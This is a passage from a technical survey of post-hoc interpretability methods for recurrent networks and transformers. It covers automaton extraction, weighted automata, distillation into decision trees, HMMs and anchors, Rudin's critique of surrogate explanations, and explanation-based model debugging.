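Now suppose that the network is right for strings with up to two 1s but accepts every string with three or more. (Real networks usually fail on longer strings, but this keeps the table small.) The first five answers are the same, so L* proposes the same automaton. If the check finds the counterexample "111", which the network accepts and the automaton rejects, L* adds this string and its beginnings to the rows. This exposes a contradiction. The network accepts both $\varepsilon$ and "11", so they have looked like the same state, but after one more 1 it rejects the first and accepts the second.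 L* therefore adds "1" as a new ending:

| String | Followed by nothing | Followed by "1" |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | accept | reject |
| 1 | reject | accept |
| 11 | accept | accept |
| 111 | accept | accept |

There are now three different rows, so the new automaton has three states: no 1s so far, one 1, and two or more. It doesn't compute parity correctly, but it reproduces the network's behavior, which is what an explanation needs to do. If the network first failed in the same way at the 101st 1, the automaton would need 101 states.

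### Checking the automaton

To find counterexamples, an analyst could try random strings, but this is slow when the automaton and the network disagree only rarely. Weiss and colleagues use a coarse division of the hidden-state space instead. It starts as a single cell, and their method explores it in parallel with the proposed automaton, symbol by symbol. There are two possible conflicts:

- The network and the automaton give different answers for a string. That string is a counterexample.
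- Two strings lead to the same cell but to different states of the automaton. Some ending must then separate the two states, so the method runs the network on both strings with that ending added. If the network contradicts the automaton, this gives a counterexample. If it agrees with the automaton, the cell is too coarse, and a classifier splits it.

In the parity network, $\varepsilon$ and "1" start out in the same cell but belong to different states. The network accepts one and rejects the other, as the automaton does, so the cell has to be split. Each later split adds only one cell, so the number of cells stays manageable even with hundreds of hidden units. (The first split is deliberately finer, so that the method doesn't settle for a tiny automaton.)

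Every counterexample is real, because the network has labelled it. But the check can end too soon. The search stops when every symbol leads back to a known cell, which for parity can happen after two or three symbols, so it could miss a failure at the 101st 1. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the cells and the automaton doesn't prove that the automaton matches the network.

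### Accurate automata and unexpected mistakes

Weiss and colleagues first used the Tomita grammars, seven standard test languages of 0s and 1s whose automata have at most five states. From GRUs with 100 hidden units per layer, the method recovered all seven correctly in under two seconds each. They then trained GRUs on random languages with three letters and ten-state automata, and limited each extraction to 30 seconds. Each row of the table covers three networks:

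| Hidden units per layer | Time | States found | Agreement with the network on strings of length 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 s (limit) | 11, 11, 155 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 11 s on average | 11, 10, 11 | 99.9% |
| 500 | 30 s (limit) | 10, 10, 10 | 99.9% |

In 54 such experiments, including some with LSTMs and smaller languages, 36 extractions finished with exactly the language the network was trained on. One extraction stopped too early, with a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

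A harder test used strings of letters and balanced parentheses. No finite automaton can handle unlimited nesting, so L* proposed automata that were correct up to some depth, and each counterexample extended that depth by one level. Within 400 seconds, the automata for both a GRU and an LSTM reached depth 8 and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of their training strings. The method also found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted, although the GRU had made no mistakes on over 44,000 training strings. Searching for counterexamples with random strings reached only depth 2 for the GRU and 3 for the LSTM.

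Such mistakes turned out to be common. The next three networks had all scored 100% on 20,000 or more training strings and on 2,000 test strings:

| Language | Strings wrongly accepted | Automaton when time ran out | Agreement with the network on training strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | `25.net`, `5x.nem` | 134 states | close to chance |
| Digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters in between | `aca11`, `blw11` | 118 states | 100% |
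| Lists in the data format JSON | `[S,,` and `[0,F` | 441 states | 100% |

The email network accepts some strings without an @ sign despite its high test score. The method found one, `25.net`, in under two seconds, whereas random sampling found none in 400 seconds.

Fidelity on typical inputs can't show whether a surrogate describes the network or only its intended task. For the digits network, L* proposed the correct automaton for the intended language after 9.5 seconds. The network had made no mistakes on its training and test strings, so this automaton would have had perfect fidelity on them. It took another 85 seconds to find the counterexample `aca11`, which the network and the automaton classify differently. For debugging, such counterexamples may be more useful than the final automaton.

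### Automata that form during training

An automaton could give the same answers as a network but work differently inside. The best evidence of a closer match comes from *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025). Van Rossem and Saxe trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden units on the parity task, in which it reported after every bit whether it had read an odd number of 1s. The training data contained all strings of up to ten bits. At each stage of training, they extracted an automaton by giving each string its own state, then merging the states of strings whose hidden vectors coincided.

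The automaton first grew into a tree with a separate branch for each training string, so the network was memorising. When the training error reached zero, the branches began to merge. Once the number of states became finite, the error on longer strings fell suddenly and at the same time for all lengths. The trained network was correct on strings of up to 10,000 bits, the longest tested.

Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by continuity. Suppose two strings have nearby hidden states and require the same outputs, and the network already produces the correct outputs for one of them. Moving the other string's state closer to that one then improves its output, so training tends to pull the two together. All 103,460 pairs of merged states required the same outputs for every continuation in the data. Automaton theory uses the same test to merge equivalent states. According to their analysis,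 merging requires enough training data and small initial weights. Without these, the network fits the training strings but does not learn the general rule.

The network also had more states than it needed, because some equivalent states never merged. The standard minimisation algorithm reduced them to two. Separate clusters of hidden states can therefore be equivalent, which is worth checking before naming clusters by inspection.

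In networks like this one, the automaton's states are separate points in the hidden space. Van Rossem and Saxe found similar results for tasks defined by random automata, but warn that an automaton may be an incomplete description when the data are more complex or continuous.

### Weighted automata for text

Natural language adds two difficulties. A text classifier outputs probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting, and its vocabulary is huge. L* needs a test row for every combination of state and symbol, so an automaton with ten states and a vocabulary of 20,000 words would need 200,000 such rows.

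A weighted automaton can be partly in several states at once. Each word $w$ has a matrix $E_w$ whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$. For a text of $n$ words, the output is

$$a\,\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{n} E_{w_t}\Big)\,b$$

where the row vector $a$ holds the starting weights of the states, the column vector $b$ holds the output that belongs to each state, and the matrices are multiplied in reading order.

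Suppose an automaton has a positive and a negative state, in which the probability of a positive review is 0.9 and 0.1 respectively, and starts with half its weight in each. "Good" moves 60% of the negative state's weight to the positive state, "slow" moves 70% of the positive state's weight to the negative one, and "but" resets both weights to one half. After "good", the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If "slow" follows directly, they become 0.24 and 0.76, for an output of 0.29. In "good but slow", they end at 0.15 and 0.85, for an output of 0.22. A word like "but", which is hard to score with importance methods, is simple to describe here because it has its own matrix, which removes the effect of earlier words.

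Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, built weighted automata from LSTMs that classify news titles by topic and comments as toxic or not. They recorded the network's output probabilities after every word and clustered them into 40 states for news and 20 for comments. They then counted how often each word moved the network from one state to another.

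Most words are too rare for this. The news data contain about 206,000 words in total but 20,317 different ones, and by their estimate half of these occur no more than about twice. Most rows in the matrices of such words are therefore empty, and the result depends heavily on how the analyst fills them. The table shows how often the automaton chose the same label as the network:

| Filling for empty rows | News topics | Toxic comments |
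|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 26% | 57% |
| Equal probabilities for all states | 60% | 86% |
| Transitions borrowed from similar states | 80% | 91% |
| Borrowed transitions, a tendency to stay in the same state, and extra sentences | 84% | 94% |

These are good results for a simple model, particularly on news, which has seven topics. But much of the fidelity comes from the analyst's guesses about missing transitions rather than from observations of the network.

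Clustering the outputs also loses some of the information in the network's hidden state. After "the food is not", the network may give nearly the same probabilities as after "the food is", even though its hidden state encodes the "not". Both phrases then fall into one cluster, so the automaton can't treat a following "good" differently. Wei and colleagues recognise that their states lose context, and they add a fixed chance of staying in the current state. This slows the loss but can't recover a "not" that the clustering left out.

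The full result is also too large for anyone to read. With 40 states, each word's matrix has 1,600 entries, or about 32 million across the full vocabulary. Wei and colleagues therefore summarise each matrix by how far the word shifts the output towards each label. This again gives a score per word, but the score applies to the whole network rather than to a single text.

### Real-valued inputs and actions

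Sensor readings have no finite alphabet. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) label each transition of the automaton with an interval of numbers instead of a symbol. Their method builds a tree from recorded runs of the network, then merges states that give the same answer and have similar hidden vectors. They tested it on versions of the Tomita grammars in which numbers from 0 to 10 replace one symbol and negative numbers down to −10 replace the other. The extracted automata had one to four states and agreed with the networks on every test string.

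This test is much easier than one on real sensor data. The user has to divide the range of inputs into classes beforehand, and in these languages the right division is obvious. If the division is too coarse, the method can detect contradictions in the recorded runs, but the user then has to find a better division.

Automata can also replace networks that choose actions. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) trains recurrent networks to act in partially observable simulated environments, then extracts finite-state controllers from them. These controllers choose each action based on the current observation and one of a small number of memory states. One of the paper's two extraction methods trains a second network, whose memory is limited to a fixed number of discrete states, to imitate the first.

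Controllers with three memory states lost little performance. On a task called "evade", the network reached its goal with a probability of about 0.85 and the controller with 0.84. On a drone task, the probability fell from 0.61 to 0.58. When the environment is known, a program can calculate a controller's performance exactly and so guarantee it, while the network's performance has to be estimated from simulations. The guarantee applies only to the controller, so the user has to deploy it instead of the network.

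A controller with only three memory states can still be hard to read, because it needs a rule for each combination of observation and memory state, and the evade task has about 158,000 possible observations. Small memories also failed on harder problems, where one controller had to work in many versions of an environment. On one such problem, the performance gap between the network and the controller widened as the network improved. A version of the imitating network without the discrete states kept up with the original, so the limited memory caused the gap.

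### Transformers

Transformers don't update a single state from symbol to symbol, so it is less clear what an automaton would describe. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, first trained a recurrent network to imitate a small BERT transformer, including its final internal vector, and then applied the method of Weiss and colleagues to the imitation. A selection of their results:

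| Language | Transformer correct | Automaton agrees with transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Strings without "000" | 100% | 100% |
| Brackets nested up to four deep | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| Even number of 0s and even number of 1s | 53.1% | 75.7% |
| Binary numbers divisible by 3 | 47.8% | 69.1% |
| Parity | 50.1% | 99.6% |

When the transformer had learned the language, the automaton usually matched it. Otherwise, the automata could grow to around 30 states, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the transformer memorised patterns instead of learning the rule. The states may also come from the recurrent network trained to imitate the transformer, since the two agreed on only 65% of strings for divisibility by 3.

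The high agreement on parity probably means very little. A transformer that is right half the time may be giving almost every string the same answer, and an automaton with one state could imitate that. The automaton was extracted from an intermediate recurrent network that agreed with the transformer on only 49.9% of strings, and the paper doesn't explain how the automaton could agree with the transformer so much more often.

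Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, argue that the recurrent imitation is unnecessary. They ran L* directly on one-layer transformers and used the vector just before the output layer as the state. For most of their test languages, all three extractions recovered the intended machine. The method also showed that transformers trained only on valid strings didn't learn to recognise when a string had become invalid, and that one common accuracy measure gave a perfect score to a transformer that had learned the wrong language.

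On parity, the transformers worked only for strings shorter than the 32 bits used in training. Two of the three extractions still finished within a quarter of a second, but on the last ten positions of 100-bit strings, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers only 49.6% of the time on average. The equivalence check has this weakness because a search that ends after short strings can't find a failure on long ones.

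Even a perfect match with an automaton would explain less about a transformer than about a recurrent network. Adriaensen and Maene point out that a transformer computes its final vector from the whole string at once. The automaton's states may correspond to real groups of vectors, but its transitions don't correspond to steps in the transformer's computation.

### Counting, nesting and size

Some tasks cannot be solved by any finite automaton. Hao built a network by hand to decide whether a string has more a's than b's. This task requires a count with no upper limit, but an automaton with 100 states can distinguish at most 100 situations. An automaton extracted from such a network can therefore be correct only up to some count, as with the balanced parentheses.

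A finite automaton can handle nested structure if the depth of nesting is limited, but it often needs a very large number of states. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) puts the number for its class of nested grammars on the order of $|N|^d$, where $|N|$ is the number of grammatical categories and $d$ is the depth. Ten categories nested five deep would need around 100,000 states, even though the grammar itself might be short. One alternative is a tree automaton, which processes a nested structure as a tree instead of a flat string. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) takes this approach for neural networks.

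A large automaton can also be the correct result. In the method of Weiss and colleagues, L* adds a state only when the network's outputs require it. The 118 states for the digits network therefore reflect what the network learned, including its mistakes. A short automaton for the intended language would leave out `aca11`.

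## Distillation into trees, rules and hidden Markov models

Automata suit networks that read a small set of symbols. For hospital records and ordinary text, researchers more often distil a network into a form its users already know, such as if-then rules or a decision tree. The phrase lists that Murdoch and Szlam extracted from LSTMs are one example. A decision tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the blood pH is below 7.3, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction.

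### Learning from the network's outputs

The network serves as a teacher and the surrogate as its student. The analyst runs the trained network $F$ on many inputs, sets the true labels aside, and fits the student $g$ to the network's outputs:

$$\min_g \sum_n \big(F(x_n) - g(x_n)\big)^2$$

These outputs are usually probabilities, which carry more information than labels. Two patients who survived have the same label, but the network may have given one a 2% risk of death and the other 45%. Labels also depend partly on chance. If a patient with a 5% risk dies, a tree trained on labels may grow a branch to fit that one case, while a tree trained on the network's output only has to reproduce the 5%. With several classes, the probabilities also show which wrong classes the network came close to predicting. Babiker, Kim and Goebel (2021), in *DISK-CSV*, call this extra information dark knowledge.

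Che, Purushotham and colleagues applied the idea to medical records in *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain* (2015). They developed it further in *Interpretable Deep Models for ICU Outcome Prediction* (2017), using data on children in intensive care with acute lung injury. One task was to predict death, and the other concerned the number of days without a ventilator. Their best teacher combined a GRU, which read the daily measurements, with an ordinary network for facts that don't change. The student was a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds together many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Because trees have no memory, the student received each day's value of each measurement as a separate input.

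Three of the researchers later patented the method. The patent, *Interpretable Deep Learning Framework for Mining and Predictive Modeling* (Liu, Che and Purushotham, 2021), gives the accuracy of each model as an AUROC. For the first task, this is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so guessing scores 0.5:

| Model | Death | Ventilator-free days |
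|---|---|---|
| Single tree, trained on labels | 0.602 | 0.579 |
| Boosted trees, trained on labels | 0.720 | 0.753 |
| GRU | 0.767 | 0.772 |
| GRU with ordinary network | 0.781 | 0.790 |
| Boosted trees, trained on a network's outputs (best version) | 0.790 | 0.789 |

The student matched the best network and clearly beat the same kind of model trained on labels. According to the review *Demystifying the Black Box*, clinicians could read the structure of its trees, a ranking of the inputs by importance, and plots of how the prediction changes with one measurement. For predicting death, the top inputs included the blood's acid-base balance on the first day and its pH a day later. But the five highest-ranked inputs had only 19% of the total importance, so a short list leaves out most of what the student's predictions depend on. Only two of those five were also in the top five of the boosted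 trees trained on labels.

The table doesn't show whether the student explains the network, because two models can have the same AUROC and be wrong about different patients. A student that is more accurate than its teacher must give different answers for some inputs. In one of Babiker and colleagues' tests, an LSTM classified 74.7% of film reviews correctly and the student trained alongside it 79.1%, so their answers differed for at least 4% of the reviews. The student also averages the vectors of all the words, which discards their order, so it can't work the same way as an LSTM.

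### Hidden Markov models

A student can also imitate how a network's state changes over time. A hidden Markov model, or HMM, is always in one of a few discrete states. At each step it moves from state $i$ to state $j$ with a fixed probability $T_{ij}$, and each state has its own probabilities for what appears next. If $p_t(i)$ is the probability of being in state $i$ after $t$ characters, the prediction for the next character $y$ is

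$$P(y_{t+1}) = \sum_i \sum_j p_t(i)\, T_{ij}\, P(y_{t+1} \mid j)$$

Krakovna and Doshi-Velez (2016), in *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models*, tried two main ways of combining HMMs with LSTMs that predict text character by character. The first is post-hoc. They saved the states of a trained LSTM and fitted an HMM with 20 discrete states to them, treating each as a cloud of similar LSTM vectors. The second is a hybrid. They trained an HMM on the text, then trained a small LSTM whose output layer also received the HMM's state probabilities, so that the LSTM only had to learn what the HMM had missed. The table shows the average log-probability of the correct next character on held-out text, where values closer to 0 are better:

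| Model | Newspaper text | Shakespeare | Linux code |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMM fitted to LSTM states | −2.58 | −2.74 | −2.74 |
| HMM trained on the text | −2.28 | −2.50 | −2.55 |
| LSTM with 10 units | −1.99 | −2.23 | −2.17 |
| Hybrid: 10 units, 20 HMM states | −1.93 | −2.16 | −2.07 |
| LSTM with 20 units | −1.72 | −2.03 | −1.88 |
| Hybrid: 20 units, 20 HMM states | −1.71 | −2.02 | −1.85 |

The post-hoc HMM predicted worse than an HMM trained without the LSTM, so it lost most of what made the LSTM good at prediction, and its states are at best a rough summary of the LSTM. The hybrid beat an LSTM with the same number of units, but its advantage shrank as the LSTM got larger. When Krakovna and Doshi-Velez trained both parts of the hybrid at once, it did worse than the LSTM alone.

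They coloured the text by state to see what the HMM and LSTM parts of a 10-unit hybrid each tracked. On Shakespeare, the HMM picked out punctuation and some vowels, while the LSTM picked out punctuation other than commas and some occurrences of "y" and "o". On Linux code, the HMM grouped brackets with punctuation, while the LSTM separated opening from closing brackets. Both tracked spaces, so their roles overlapped. The hybrid is a new model, so its states don't explain an already trained LSTM.

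### Anchors

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains one prediction, and others like it, with a rule, whereas a student for the whole network also has to cover inputs that a simple model fits badly. The rule, called an anchor, is a set of conditions that almost guarantees the prediction, whatever the rest of the input contains. For an LSTM that classified "This movie is not bad" as positive, the anchor was the presence of "not" and "bad". LIME, the same team's earlier method, gives each word a weight but doesn't show in which other sentences "not" counts as positive.

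Two numbers describe an anchor $A$. Let $D$ be a distribution of altered versions $z$ of the input $x$, with $A(z) = 1$ if $z$ meets the conditions:

$$\text{precision}(A) = P_{z \sim D}\big(F(z) = F(x) \mid A(z) = 1\big), \qquad \text{coverage}(A) = P_{z \sim D}\big(A(z) = 1\big)$$

The method looks for the rule with the largest coverage among those with a precision of at least 0.95. It starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten best candidates. It has to estimate precision by running the network on samples, so it uses most of its runs on candidates that are hard to tell apart.

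For text, the altered versions replace the other words with similar ones of the same part of speech, and the 95% guarantee covers only sentences produced this way. It doesn't cover "This movie is bad and not funny", which also contains "not" and "bad", because the sampling would never produce that sentence from "This movie is not bad".

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether anchors help people predict a model's behaviour. They showed 26 students one explanation and asked them to predict the model's output for new cases, or to answer "I don't know". Two tasks used tables of personal data, to predict income and rearrest, and two used questions about a picture:

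| Task | Correct, with LIME | Correct, with an anchor | Cases attempted, LIME | Cases attempted, anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68.3% | 100% | 89.2% | 43.1% |
| Rearrest | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% |
| Picture 1 | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% |
| Picture 2 | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% |

The percentages of correct predictions count only the cases people attempted. On income, people with LIME predicted roughly 61% of all cases correctly and 28% incorrectly, while people with an anchor predicted 43% correctly and none incorrectly. Anchors are therefore better when a wrong belief about the model is harmful. They also halved the time per prediction on this task. After a second explanation, however, the LIME group was slightly more precise on income, at 89.9% against 87.4%.

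Anchors are least useful for borderline cases. When the model gave one man a 57% chance of a high salary, the anchor needed nine conditions, including country, race, age and occupation. Such a rule applies to hardly anyone else and shows little except that the case was close.

### Training the network to suit the tree

If a small tree imitates a network badly, another solution is to change the network. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, add a penalty during training for being hard to imitate:

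$$\min_W \; \sum_n \text{loss}\big(y_n, F(x_n; W)\big) + \lambda\, \Omega(W)$$

Wu and colleagues calculate $\Omega(W)$ by fitting a decision tree to the network's current predictions and counting the average number of tests an input passes through to reach a leaf. A larger $\lambda$ gives a network that a shorter tree can imitate. Training needs the slope of the penalty, but fitting a tree involves yes-or-no choices, which have no slope. They therefore train a second, small network to estimate $\Omega$ from the weights $W$, and use the slope of that estimate. On speech recordings, this less than doubled the training time.

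On artificial data, a GRU trained with tree regularisation reached an AUROC of about 0.9 with a tree that needed 10 tests on average. With the usual penalties on large weights, the tree needed over 25. The final tree agreed with its GRU on 81% to 93% of test examples, depending on the task.

A specialist in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, reviewed two of the trees. The specialist found it sensible that the tree for mechanical ventilation tested oxygen, carbon dioxide and breathing rate. The tree for death in hospital gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk and some with organ failure a low one. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that the data lacked important variables. But this tree had the lowest fidelity of all, 81%, so the GRU may not share its odd predictions. Checking the GRU's own predictions for those patients would show whether it does.

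Tree regularisation isn't purely post-hoc, because the penalty changes the network's weights. It can't explain a network already in use; it can only produce a replacement that is easier to explain. The GRU still makes the predictions and the tree is a separate model, so the two can disagree, as in any other distillation.

### Language models as teachers

Rules over words seem too weak to imitate a large language model. *J-Miner* (2026) distils language models fine-tuned for yes-or-no classification into rules over the model's internal variables. On five tasks, rules built from 32 words agreed with the classifier 74.6% of the time, while rules built from a single internal variable agreed 80.4% of the time and rules built from 16 variables 91.6%. Over all six tasks, 16 variables averaged 88.8%. Always giving the classifier's most common answer would have agreed 50% to 57% of the time, depending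 on the task. But a rule over internal variables is readable only if someone can work out what the variables stand for, which raises the same difficulties as naming hidden units.

Some recent trees are built from a language model's knowledge but don't imitate its decisions. In *From Prompts to Trees* (2026), the model writes rules for classifying tabular data, and a statistical procedure arranges them into a tree. The tree inherits the model's gaps and biases, but it doesn't necessarily show how the model would classify a case.

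A larger student model isn't always a closer copy of the original network. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) distilled a network that operates a simulated power grid into a decision tree and a random forest. The tree, with 100 leaves, chose the same action as the network in 78.3% of test states, while the forest, with about 190,000 nodes, did so in only 63.3%. The network's action was nearly always among the tree's top three, but that isn't enough to show an operator why the network chose one action over another.

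### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a surrogate that matched the network perfectly would make the network unnecessary, while one that matches it 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. Users who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them. Rudin recommends using models that are readable from the start. In one example, three rules about age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary program used in US courts that needs over 130 inputs.

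The first part of the argument applies well to the intensive-care student. It was as accurate as its teacher, so a hospital could use it directly, and its trees would then show how the predictions are made. But perfect fidelity doesn't guarantee a readable model. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that any random forest or set of boosted trees can be converted into a single tree that gives the same output for every input. Even the smallest such tree may be far too large to read.

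Readable models are also harder to build for sequences than for tables. Wu and colleagues found that trees trained directly on the data were noticeably less accurate than their regularised GRUs. Ribeiro and colleagues think almost no readable rule-based models are suitable for text.

Rudin's second point is weaker if the user knows where the surrogate fails. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying decision trees, reports a surrogate's fidelity for each leaf. A tree with 90% fidelity might send 80% of inputs to leaves with 98% fidelity and the rest to leaves with 58%, and a user could rely on the first group and ignore the second. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) applies similar caution. Its tree takes over decisions from a language model, but a rule is trusted only after the model has confirmed it in more than one episode, and all other cases go back to the model.

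Limiting a surrogate to part of the input space can also help. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) fits separate trees to regions that people define in advance, for cases where one tree fits the whole network poorly. An anchor is more limited still, since it applies only to inputs that meet its conditions. Such an explanation can be accurate but covers too few inputs to replace the network.

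### Same answers, different reasons

These replies don't address Rudin's more serious objection that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while relying on different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS's scores, found that race mattered in the formula, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. A formula that includes race can closely match the scores even if COMPAS doesn't use race.

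A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a network calls a review negative if it contains "slow" or "rude", and ignores "but". Student A calls a review negative if it contains "slow", and student B if it contains "but". They are tested on 100 reviews:

| Reviews | Words present | Network | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | "slow", "but" | negative | negative | negative |
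| 10 | "slow" | negative | negative | positive |
| 10 | "rude", "but" | negative | positive | negative |
| 50 | none of the three | positive | positive | positive |

Both students agree with the network on 90 reviews. All three models make the same prediction for the 30 reviews in the first row, but A's explanation is true though incomplete, while B's is false. Even measuring fidelity leaf by leaf would not reveal this difference.

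Editing the reviews shows the difference between A and B. If the analyst deletes "but" everywhere, the network's answers don't change and A still agrees with it on 90 reviews, but B calls every review positive and its fidelity falls to 50%. A fidelity score is therefore much better evidence if the test includes inputs that break the usual correlations. Wu and colleagues measured fidelity on ordinary test examples, so even the trees with 93% fidelity may test different measurements from the ones the GRUs rely on.

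## What people can correct with an explanation in hand

Even a correct explanation of a network may not let its reader correct the network. Suppose a decision tree correctly shows that a network calls reviews negative when they contain "slow", and a user objects because many of those reviews are about slow-cooked lamb. Deleting the tree's branch for "slow" doesn't change the network's weights, so the network will still call those reviews negative.

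Adjusting the network requires something the user can edit, a rule that turns the edit into a change in the network, and a check that the behaviour changed as intended and not elsewhere. Each family of post-hoc explanation supplies only part of this:

| Explanation | Something to edit | Rule for changing the network | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state display | Only the units behind the plot, with separate software | None | None |
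| Token scores | The scores, which a user can mark as wrong | None | New scores for the same text, but nothing about other texts |
| Surrogate | Its states, rules or branches | None, because edits change only the surrogate | Fidelity, which measures agreement and not improvement |

Somebody therefore has to add the rule, and the same explanation can lead to quite different changes. (Activation steering and prototype models such as ProSeNet, which come later, supply more of what is missing.)

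### One word and several possible repairs

*DeepSeer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a fictional developer, Alice, whose recurrent network classifies online comments as toxic or harmless. The network labels one comment harmless even though it contains the insult "ugly head". The paper's tool, also called DeepSeer, feeds the hidden state after each word into the output layer, which gives the label the network would assign if the text ended there. This label is toxic after "ugly head" and changes to harmless at "quarters". A token score would probably also point to "quarters" as the source of the error.

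Alice searches the training data and finds "quarters" in 27 harmless comments and one toxic comment. She concludes that the network has learned a false link between the word and harmless comments.

The count is weak evidence for this. Harmless comments make up 92% of her training data, so if a word is unrelated to toxicity, about 26 of the 28 comments containing it would be harmless. Chance alone would produce 27 or more about a third of the time. Replacing "quarters" with another neutral word would be a better test. If the label still changes, the network is forgetting the insult whatever word comes next.

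Even if Alice is right about the word, she has several options:

- Relabelling helps only if some of the 28 comments have the wrong label.
- Adding toxic comments that contain "quarters" weakens the link, but someone has to find or write them, and other neutral words may have the same problem.
- Penalising the word's importance during further training targets the link directly, but requires control of the training process.
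- Retraining with a different architecture may cure the forgetting, but any other behaviour may change too.

Alice plans to collect more comments containing the word and retrain the model, and to try an LSTM with attention. The story ends before we learn whether either plan works.

### The feedback loop

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, reviewed 15 studies in which people or simulated users corrected language-processing models with the help of explanations. In each study, the user sees an explanation and gives feedback on it, and the developer or an automatic routine then uses the feedback to update the model. This process can run once or many times.

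There are three ways to make the update. The most direct is to change the model's parameters, which works when people can read them. A naive Bayes classifier, for example, combines a separate weight for each word, so a user can raise or lower the weight of "slow". An LSTM has no such weight, because each of its parameters affects the response to many words.

People can also correct a model by changing its training data. Ribeiro and colleagues had used LIME to show that a newsgroup classifier relied on words such as "Posting". To fix this, they showed crowd workers LIME's explanations for ten predictions, deleted from the training data the words that the workers marked as irrelevant, and retrained the classifier. They did this for three rounds, and the classifier generalised better after each one.

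The third way is to change the training process, for instance by adding a penalty or disabling part of the model. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found no study that tested which of these techniques suits which task or architecture. Ten of the 15 studies used simple classifiers such as naive Bayes and logistic regression, and only one used an LSTM, in a side experiment.

People who correct predictions one by one can make a model worse overall, so the developer needs to check its general performance after every update. People tend to comment on the few features that surprise them most, and laypeople are poor at choosing numerical weights. In one study, some participants expected the model to improve after their session even if they had given no feedback. Participants in that study were most frustrated when they could see explanations but not respond to them.

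### Penalising importance on irrelevant words

Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, describe the usual way to train a network on words that people have marked. It adds a second term to the ordinary classification loss:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{class}} + \sum_i \mathrm{dist}(a_i, \hat a_i)$$

Here $\hat a_i$ is the importance that a method such as gradients assigns to word $i$, and $a_i$ is the importance the user thinks the word should have. Often $a_i$ is 1 for relevant words and 0 for all others.

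Suppose Alice objects only to "quarters", so the sum has one term, with a target of 0. If the word's score is 0.6 and the distance is the squared difference, the penalty is 0.36. Further training might lower the score to 0.1 and the penalty to 0.01, as long as the classification loss doesn't rise by more than the penalty falls.

This supplies the editable part and the rule, but the rule acts on the score. If the score isn't faithful, training can satisfy the penalty without changing the network's behaviour much. If the score is based on gradients, for example, training could push the gates towards their flat regions, hiding the influence of "quarters" without removing it. Replacing the word in new comments and checking whether the label changes would reveal this, but recalculating the gradients would not.

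The user's judgement can also be wrong, for instance if someone marks "but" as irrelevant because it seems an empty word.

Hartmann and Sonntag found almost no studies that compare ways of learning from such marks. In one that did, the penalty worked slightly better than training the network to predict the marks as a second task, and it needed fewer examples. In a document classification study, marking words took annotators about twice as long as giving only a label.

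### Disabling learned features

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) lets people edit the network's features instead of its scores for words. It uses convolutional networks, which detect short phrases anywhere in a text. The last layer before the output holds 30 features, each responding to certain phrases. For every feature, relevance propagation finds the phrases in the training texts that activate it most, and a word cloud displays them. Crowd workers see only the cloud and choose the class it fits. If the majority choice differs from the class the feature supports in the network, FIND disables the feature.

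The network's output is

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big((W \odot Q)\,f + b\big)$$

where $f$ is the vector of features, $W$ holds their weights for each class and $Q$ is a table of ones. Disabling feature $i$ means setting column $i$ of $Q$ to zero. FIND then retrains the remaining output weights on the original data, and leaves the layers that compute the features unchanged.

Suppose a network separates posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and one feature adds 1.5 to the score for atheism whenever the name "Keith" appears (the number is invented). If someone disables that feature, the name adds nothing to the score. Retraining can then give more weight to a feature that responds to the word "atheists".

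Names were a problem in this task because a few people had written many of the newsgroup posts. Workers disabled about 14 of the 30 features on average. The F1 score fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on new posts from the same newsgroups, but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the two subjects. This is the desired pattern, since the names were useful only within the newsgroups.

In another experiment, networks classified biographies as those of surgeons or nurses, and often misclassified female surgeons and male nurses. After workers disabled about 11 features, a measure of the gender gap in false positives fell from 0.250 to 0.163, and the corresponding measure for false negatives fell from 0.338 to 0.149.

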